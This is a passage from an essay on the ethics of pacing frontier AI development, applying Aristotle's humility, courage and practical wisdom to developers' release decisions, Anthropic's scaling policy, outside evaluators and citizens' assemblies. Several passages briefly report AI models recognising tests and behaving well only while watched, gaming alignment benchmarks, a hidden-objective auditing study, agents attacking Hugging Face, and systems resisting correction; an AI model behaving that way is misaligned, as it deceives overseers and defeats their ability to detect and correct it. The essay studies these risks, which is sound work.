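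There is some reason to expect detection to get harder. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so more months of similar tests would reveal nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the benchmark. In November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

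Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of danger rises from 2 to 10 per cent with the next model, while the chance that waiting reveals it falls from 50 to 5 per cent. The expected loss from releasing the model grows fivefold, but *pd* falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so waiting prevents half as much expected loss. This makes delay with the old methods a poor remedy, but it does not make release safe. The developer should improve its methods before it builds the model, or not build it.

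Giving reviewers more access might raise *d*, but METR's next project at Anthropic suggests a limit to how much access helps. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of that work, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The study itself, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports the difficulty Jasanoff described: much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

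Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. If that is right, the redaction lowers *q*. It also lowers *d*, because researchers elsewhere can't check the interpretation or improve on it.

Anthropic once had a policy under which not knowing was a reason to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and Calvin complains that the third version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The test partly supports him, because stopping alone can do more harm than good when *q* is larger than *pd*. But a company that wants to continue has an interest in a high estimate of *q*, and a humble company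 would let someone else check that estimate.

Researchers can also check *d* by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. Four teams and one planted fault are too few to give a value for *d*, and a fault that arises by accident in a much stronger model may be harder to find. Still, a developer that repeated the exercise with each new model would have some evidence of what its next wait was likely to reveal.

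## Courage: who bears the danger and who pays for restraint

An executive can know that his company ought to wait and still release a model, because waiting would lose it customers or its lead. He is humble enough to see the danger but too afraid of that loss to act on it. People who want to press ahead can also claim courage, as Thompson could when he accepted "Live Free or Die". To judge who is courageous, we have to ask what each side fears, whose lives it is risking and what it stands to lose.

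### What courageous people fear

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes courage as a mean in feelings of fear and confidence. A coward fears too much and despairs easily, while a rash man is confident about things that really are terrible. Courageous people still feel fear, and Aristotle thinks that a good man minds dying more than most because he has a better life to lose.

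Courage also needs a worthy purpose. Aristotle calls a man who dies to escape poverty a coward, because he is running away from something unpleasant. He allows that the best soldiers may be men with nothing to live for, who "sell their life for trifling gains", but he does not call them brave. We therefore cannot tell whether a developer who takes a huge risk is courageous until we know what the risk is for.

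Aristotle says that some people only look brave, such as those who are confident because they have won so often before. A developer that has released ten models without a disaster may feel the same about the eleventh, although it is more powerful than the others. He also mentions professional soldiers, who stay calm because they have seen many false alarms but run when they are outnumbered. AI developers have had false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse, then released it with little visible harm. Someone who stays calm about today's models because of GPT-2 is relying on experience of a much weaker system.

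Aristotle confined courage in the strict sense to facing death, above all in battle. He said that some men who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence, and he did not count this as courage. By that standard, no company could show courage by giving up revenue. Vallor's "intelligent fear and hope" covers moral and material dangers of every kind, so it can apply to an executive who risks his position to avoid doing wrong. Her emphasis on hope has some basis in Aristotle, who called confidence the mark of a hopeful disposition.

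Vallor also draws on Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC. Mengzi wrote that he wanted both to live and to do right, but would do right if he had to choose, so there were troubles he would not avoid. In the same passage he observed that even a starving beggar will refuse food from someone who treats him with contempt, while an official will accept an enormous salary without asking whether he should. Mengzi thought everyone begins with the beggar's sense of shame but that large rewards can make people lose it, which may be a risk for anyone with shares in an AI company.

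### Danger to other people

In chapter 9 of *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor takes up Mengzi's phrase about troubles while discussing autonomous weapons. A soldier who sends a machine to fight for him avoids the danger that the people it attacks still face. Some ethicists of war have concluded that drone pilots, who kill from thousands of miles away, need rules more than they need a soldier's traditional virtues.

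AI executives are in a somewhat similar position. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital, the patients would suffer first. In the worst case, where AI killed everyone, the executives would die too, but their willingness to risk their own lives gives them no right to risk anyone else's. Imposing a danger on others isn't courageous, even for someone who shares it.

Leaders, however, sometimes have to take risks with other people's lives. In June 1944 Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied forces in western Europe, postponed the invasion of Normandy by a day because of bad weather, then ordered it to go ahead based on a forecast that the storm would ease. His order endangered more than 150,000 men, many of them conscripts. Before the landings he wrote a short statement accepting all the blame in case they failed. Although he was not on the beach, his decision surely required courage,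 because he had to face the possibility that he was sending thousands of men to die for nothing, and he was prepared to answer for it.

If Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, a developer that refused to put anyone at any risk would also be failing people. So endangering others does not by itself make a decision rash. But Eisenhower had no financial stake in attacking early, and elected governments had given him his task and could dismiss him. An AI executive who compares himself to a general needs something to replace that authority.

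Imposing a risk cannot require the consent of every person exposed to it. Eisenhower's conscripts had not consented individually, and if everyone in the world had to agree to a new technology, any one person could block it. Customers accept some risk when they sign up for a model, but Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, had accepted none. When dangers reach beyond customers, the people at risk need someone outside the company who can refuse on their behalf, and the company has to pay for the harm it does. Payment afterwards may be enough for stolen data, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to compensate, so the more a release could destroy, the more protection has to come from checks beforehand.

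Outsiders also need to know what they are deciding about. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI. In a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that this is impossible unless companies tell the public about their training runs and internal use of models. An executive who conceals a danger and then releases the model takes the decision away from the people who would be harmed.

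### The price for a company and its executives

Holding back takes courage only if you stand to lose something by it. A company mainly stands to lose revenue and its position among its rivals. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the American military, OpenAI and Google were reportedly soon negotiating to take it up, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic lost the business, and its refusal did not stop the military from looking elsewhere.

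Investors add to the pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and Amodei announced the delay in training eleven days later. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that by 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price. Investors evidently did not panic, which is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to hold back, but also suggests that a six-week delay did not take much courage.

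An executive who slows down his company risks his job if investors lose patience. His legal risk is small, since American courts rarely overrule business decisions that directors make in good faith. He takes a greater legal risk if he and his rivals agree to slow down.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. They say the agreement was largely made on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that it will reduce the value of their subscriptions. They object to rivals who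 "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The evidence that Huamani describes looks weak. American courts require proof of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are not enough by themselves. Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit his company to any particular delay. The plaintiffs also point to a letter that AI employees published in July, but it was addressed to the government, and the courts generally protect competitors who petition the government together. Still, plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case may worry a company's lawyers.

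Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant these companies an exemption. Executives who want to be careful therefore face the least legal risk when they slow down alone, which is also when they lose the most to their rivals.

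### The price for an employee

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

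Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the researcher left after four months, two months before he would have begun to own his Anthropic shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI. But he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and so gave up future earnings in one of the best-paid professions in the world.

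His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

Coxon also said that people at the companies sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI or China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of what looks like boldness in the race is fear. Aristotle thought that most rash people are a mixture of rashness and cowardice. Fear of competitors can likewise make a company too confident about the technology it is building.

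Two senior researchers publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. By staying, both men kept their salaries, but they also kept the chance to find faults in a model before its release, which Coxon gave up. Whether staying is brave depends on whether they use that chance when doing so could hurt them.

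Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Someone who does so may be closer to Aristotle's coward, who lacks confidence and despairs too soon, though he may think he is being realistic.

Employees have sometimes been unable to speak as freely as these three. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. Six of the 13 signed the complaint anonymously.

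### A letter that made speaking cheaper

By July 2026 speaking up had become much easier. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386.

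The signatories asked the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Most signatories risked little by signing the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, that Amodei signed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Even so, the signatories on the first evening made up only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to rough estimates based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

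Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the signatories were too mild in writing that a better future was "not guaranteed" when many experts see a real chance that AI will destroy civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is greater than the letter suggests, but defends the wording because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

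Both have a point. Soares is asking for frankness, which takes more courage. But a letter can be useful without being brave, because people are less afraid to speak once they know how many others agree with them. The Google and OpenAI employees who wrote about military AI understood this. They said the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

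### Five developers and one release

Even if every developer were brave and well-meaning, leaving each to decide for itself would produce too many dangerous releases. Suppose that five developers have built similar models, which are in fact too dangerous to release. Each developer judges independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one of them releases its model is therefore

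1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or about 41 per cent. With *N* developers, each with a chance *p* of this mistake, the figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. The paper compares it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the object's value. In the example, the most optimistic developer ends up deciding for everyone, even if nobody is greedy or especially careless.

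A bold developer that releases a dangerous model therefore exposes the world to it whatever the other four do, while a cautious one restrains only itself. If one of the five resolves never to release such a model, the chance that somebody does falls from 41 to 34 per cent. If four of them resolve not to, it is still 10 per cent. Those four bear the full burden of restraint, yet the fifth can undo the benefit by releasing a dangerous model.

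Because of this asymmetry, if four competent rivals have decided that a model of this kind is too dangerous and a fifth disagrees, the fifth has probably made a mistake. It should ask for much stronger evidence before it goes ahead, though a developer that prides itself on defying the consensus will ask for less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold in a simple model with four agents who cannot consult one another. Each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical size of its own errors.

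Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors are not independent and they may all miss the same fault. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10 per cent rather than 41 per cent, but comparing their assessments would not reduce it. Releases also differ in how harmful they are, since a company can withdraw some models but not published weights.

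When errors are independent, deciding together makes a dangerous release much less likely. If the five developers voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong for a dangerous release to go ahead, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent. American biologists made a somewhat similar joint decision in 1974, when they agreed to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks. They kept to the agreement until they met at Asilomar in California the following February. But most of them were academics, whereas a vote by competing companies on whether any of them may release a product is very close to what the plaintiffs in California want to prevent.

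Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought using it would be wrong. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who declined to build frontier AI, as well as the billions of people a release could affect.

Collective decisions can also go wrong in the other direction. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, and too many good ideas fail. If five regulators each had to approve a model, they would probably reject some that were safe. Any one developer can likewise block a slowdown that needs every developer to join. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to join a worthwhile slowdown, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41 per cent. Without a way to bind everyone, mistakes about releases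 and mistakes about slowing down both speed up the race.

### What courage can require

A company cannot excuse a release that it believes is wrong by saying that a rival would do the same. Mengzi did not make the duty to do right depend on whether it would work. Courage obliges a company to support rules that would bind both it and its rivals, including rules that would make it lose its lead. But courage does not oblige it to ruin itself by giving up work that it has good reason to think is safe, merely because slower progress would be better for the world.

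Executives can be asked to tell investors plainly that safety may reduce their returns, and to accept dismissal rather than approve a release they think reckless. The antitrust suit does not excuse inaction, because the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Legislators who want companies to be careful could make caution less costly by specifying what competitors may agree on or by imposing the same limits on all of them.

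An employee who knows of a serious danger should report it, and should go outside the company if nobody inside will act. Courage doesn't require everyone to resign as Coxon did. Someone with an American work visa usually has at most sixty days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, so resigning is riskier for her than for a colleague with American citizenship and savings. The mean between cowardice and rashness depends on the person, and she might do more good by staying and documenting the danger.

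Restraint can be cowardly. In the early 1990s New York State began publishing death rates for each heart surgeon's patients. Many surgeons later told researchers that they had turned away very ill patients mainly because of the published figures. The surgeons looked careful, but the patients they refused suffered for it. A developer would be doing the same if it held back a diagnostic model because one widely reported error might hurt its share price, despite good evidence that the model was safe and that hospitals needed it.

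The same fear can make a company hold back a warning. If its tests reveal a danger that other developers' models probably share, it may quietly delay its own model to avoid the embarrassment of explaining why. Its customers are then safe from that model, but its rivals may release theirs without knowing what to look for.

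## Practical wisdom: rules, judgement and who should judge

A developer can admit what it doesn't know, accept the losses that come with restraint, and still release a model too early or too late. Getting the timing right takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle discusses in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

### Deliberation, particulars and experience

People with practical wisdom deliberate well, which for Aristotle means reaching a good end by sound reasoning and in a suitable time. A lucky guess does not count, and neither does a right answer that comes too late, as when a company takes four months to decide that a fault is dangerous while customers keep using the model. Aristotle repeats a saying that people should deliberate slowly and then act quickly.

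Good deliberation also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less able to help a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is good for him. Similarly, an executive who knows that capable models can deceive their testers also needs to know what this model did in last week's tests.

Aristotle thought that young people could be excellent mathematicians but not yet practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience. The AGI leader who told Vallor that she must be bad at maths seems to have expected mathematical ability to substitute for practical wisdom.

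Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean skill at finding the means to any goal, good or bad, so wise people need it but swindlers have it too. An executive who is only clever could work out the shortest delay that would satisfy the press, whereas a wise one would start from what the safety work requires.

Prudential judgment, in Vallor's account, also serves a good end, and a developer usually has more ways to pursue that end than it first thinks. Besides releasing or withholding a model, it can offer the model to a few users, remove one dangerous ability, or warn rivals about a fault.

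### Experience of something new

If practical wisdom depends on experience, it is hard to see how anyone could have it about a system nobody has used. The usual reply is that developers can gain experience gradually, by giving a model to a few people first and to more as they learn. Drug companies test new medicines this way.

Small trials help only if people wait for the results. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave six healthy men the first human doses of a drug called TGN1412. They used a five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys, but they started the infusions only about ten minutes apart. Within hours all six were gravely ill and their organs began to fail. All survived, but if the researchers had watched the first man until the evening, the other five would never have received the drug. A developer makes the same mistake if it releases a model to a hundred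 companies and then to everyone a week later, when the faults it fears take a month to appear.

Rapid progress makes this kind of waiting harder. When Anthropic (2026) explained a rewrite of its safety policy in February, it described a long laboratory trial it had supported to find out whether its models made biological weapons more likely. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company in this position keeps gaining experience with models it has already replaced. Some of that experience will apply to the next model, but nobody can be sure how much. A slower pace would let more of it arrive in time to be useful.

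Staged release also begins too late to reveal some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo hopes to do the earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an exercise inside the company, so a cautious release to customers would not have prevented it.

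When harm is irreversible, a trial may cause the disaster it should help people avoid. Pilots and airlines have partly solved this problem by studying near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to a system run by NASA, so the industry can learn what would cause some crashes before they happen. AI developers could treat incidents like the one in July the same way. This works as long as large failures resemble small ones, which is doubtful for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

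### What Anthropic has promised about pausing

People who distrust their future judgement can set rules in advance. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published framework of its kind. The policy linked capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards that Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

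The commitment always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces them up to the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current rules and lists earlier changes.

| Version | Anthropic's position on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities, and might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
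| 2.0, October 2024 | It would not train or deploy a model without the required safeguards, but might lower them if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It dropped the general commitment and promised to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate |
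| 3.4, July 2026 | It kept these terms, but narrowed the definition of the threshold on which the promised delays depend |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will hold back until it is at least as careful as they are. It promises no delay if it is level with a careless rival, and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Amodei thinks that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise may seldom apply.

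A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has brought about the "dramatic acceleration" that Cotra believes has already happened. In July Anthropic added that it would not count AI making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been if the overall rate was steady or falling. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Although a number was fixed in advance, deciding whether this crosses the threshold still requires someone to judge whether progress on such tasks represents progress in general, and whether it will accelerate further.

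OpenAI made a firmer promise in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If a model reached the "Critical" level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it was ahead. But that level was very high. For self-improvement, one sign of it was a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, whereas Anthropic's policy specified a doubling of pace. As at Anthropic, careless competitors can weaken the rules. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged doing so.

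Both frameworks deal mainly with what particular models can do, so a company could meet every requirement while the field as a whole went too fast. Anthropic seems to recognise this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company treats the speed of research as a separate question in its October roadmap and plans to produce a policy framework on it in January.

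### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February rewrite of the policy, uses this image. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

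Anthropic has always been able to release itself from the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because nobody outside the company has to agree to changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a hostile state. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. That argument may be sound, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have found it as persuasive if the old standard had been easy to meet.

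There is also a good case for changing rules. Aristotle says in Book V of the *Ethics* that lawmakers have to speak in general terms and cannot foresee every case. He compares good judgement to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone. Anthropic (2026) gives a small example in its published history of the policy. It once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because its staff were improving their methods, and it says the tests were better as a result. It then extended the interval to six months.

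Its thresholds caused more serious trouble. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Williams and Freund describe another difficulty. If reaching a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has a reason to be dishonest about having reached it.

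Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which it thought would leave it behind less careful rivals. It could have kept it and relied on the exception when the time came. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why, which is what it did. They prefer the last option because it is more honest, although they admit that it makes the release of dangerously risky models more likely. They also note that a pause would have shown the world how seriously Anthropic took the danger, in a way that a report cannot.

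Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's defence that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that some would be less careful, so this was a better reason for not making the promise than for abandoning it later.

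A fourth course would have been to keep a commitment to pause and let someone else decide when it applied. Medical researchers often do this. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, tested a form of hormone therapy on more than 16,000 women. Before the trial began, its organisers decided how much extra breast cancer would be grounds for stopping, and an independent board watched the results. In 2002 the figures exceeded that limit. The board weighed them against the benefits and recommended stopping, and the trial ended three years early. The organisers had chosen the evidence and the limit in advance, but left room for judgement by people who had no stake in continuing. Such a board would have removed the temptation to misreport a threshold, but it would not have solved Anthropic's problem with careless rivals.

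Developers have not always used their discretion to move faster. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model, a step Amodei describes as voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's offer to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The offer's weakness is that Anthropic will decide whether it is satisfied while losing something with each further week of delay.

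### Judging in one's own cause

Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain could ruin people's judgement about what to do, but not their judgement about geometry, so he said that temperance preserves practical wisdom. Someone who badly wants a certain result may reason well from premises that her wish has distorted.

In an experiment published in 1995, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards. All the students read the same evidence, but those who already had a side seem to have read it in their own favour.

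The experiment supports choosing standards before anyone knows which answer will benefit them. Anthropic was closer to that position in 2023 than it is now, as a listed company with a model waiting to be released. But promises are easy to make when they won't have to be kept for years, which may be why so many prove unrealistic.

Thompson applies a similar suspicion to pacing itself. He believes the leading companies are genuinely concerned about safety, but notes that slower progress would also solve several of their business problems. He calls these problems "overhangs" and blames them on how fast the models have improved. One concerns capability. Thompson had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be very profitable because a good agent needs a close fit between the model and its "harness", the software that connects it to tools and files. He has since become less sure. Microsoft told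 him that its own harness can switch between models from different companies, including models with published weights. If customers can change models that easily, a leading company could well use a quieter period to build products that people will not want to leave.

The stock market's reaction gives his argument some support. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay. Amodei replies in his November essay that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Both could be true, since a company can sometimes make sacrifices and at other times profit from its caution.

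A mixed motive does not make a decision wrong. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, when it had good prospects of selling substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Whether the limits were justified depended on atmospheric chemistry, whatever DuPont hoped to earn. Likewise, whether developers should slow down depends on the danger and on what they would do with the extra time.

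If a delay serves both safety and sales, outsiders should still expect it to end when it stops serving sales, unless something else holds the company to it. They can learn more from restraint on internal use, because a company that wants time to sell its existing products gains much less from keeping a new model out of its own research than from postponing the model's release.

### Who should decide

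Aristotle observes in the *Politics* that doctors who fall ill send for other doctors, because they cannot trust their judgement of their own case. A sick doctor may know more medicine than the doctor treating them. Similarly, company leaders know more than anyone else about their models. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether the risks are acceptable. Approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is also needed, but only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals impose anyway.

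Knowing what a model can do does not entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right, since a world that accepted no bad results would have no cars or surgery. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

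Outside evaluators can at least examine what they are judging. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in its offices. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

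None of this lets the evaluators block a training run or a release. In September, Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the same power. American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank cannot remove their examiners. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's sharply critical October review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But evaluators that can only publish their findings still depend on others to act on them.

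Legislators could bind every company in their country at once, but they would need to see the evidence first. When the Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, White declined to provide the full report, partly because the missing information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's fear of speeding up other developers is a more serious reason for withholding it, but parliaments already have ways to handle secrets. In Britain, a small parliamentary committee reviews the work of the intelligence agencies in private. Legislators could require similar access to AI companies.

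Elected representatives do not always follow public opinion on the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown. He could answer that the pollsters worded the question differently, and that people who say "too fast" have not necessarily considered how delay might hold back medicine or weaken the United States in its competition with China.

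A citizens' assembly is meant to let ordinary people consider such things. Organisers usually choose the members by lot so that they resemble the population. The members question experts and deliberate before making recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose an assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

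Landemore and Tang start from a problem in game theory. They think that the race between companies, and the one between the United States and China, resemble a stag hunt. In this story, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose that a country values a shared slowdown at 4 and racing at 3, whatever its rival does, while slowing down alone is worth nothing to it. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down too, slowing is the better choice when

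4*p* > 3,

that is, when *p* is above three-quarters. Neither country needs a world government to force it. Each needs good reason to believe that the other will keep its word.

For this, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness whom all parties find credible. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness if the companies hire them and set the thresholds, because a rival government would have little reason to trust the result. An assembly independent of both sides might be more credible.

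The argument depends on the payoffs in the example. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 rather than 3, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, and no witness could change that. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the country that held it. So their proposal works only for governments that already take the danger seriously.

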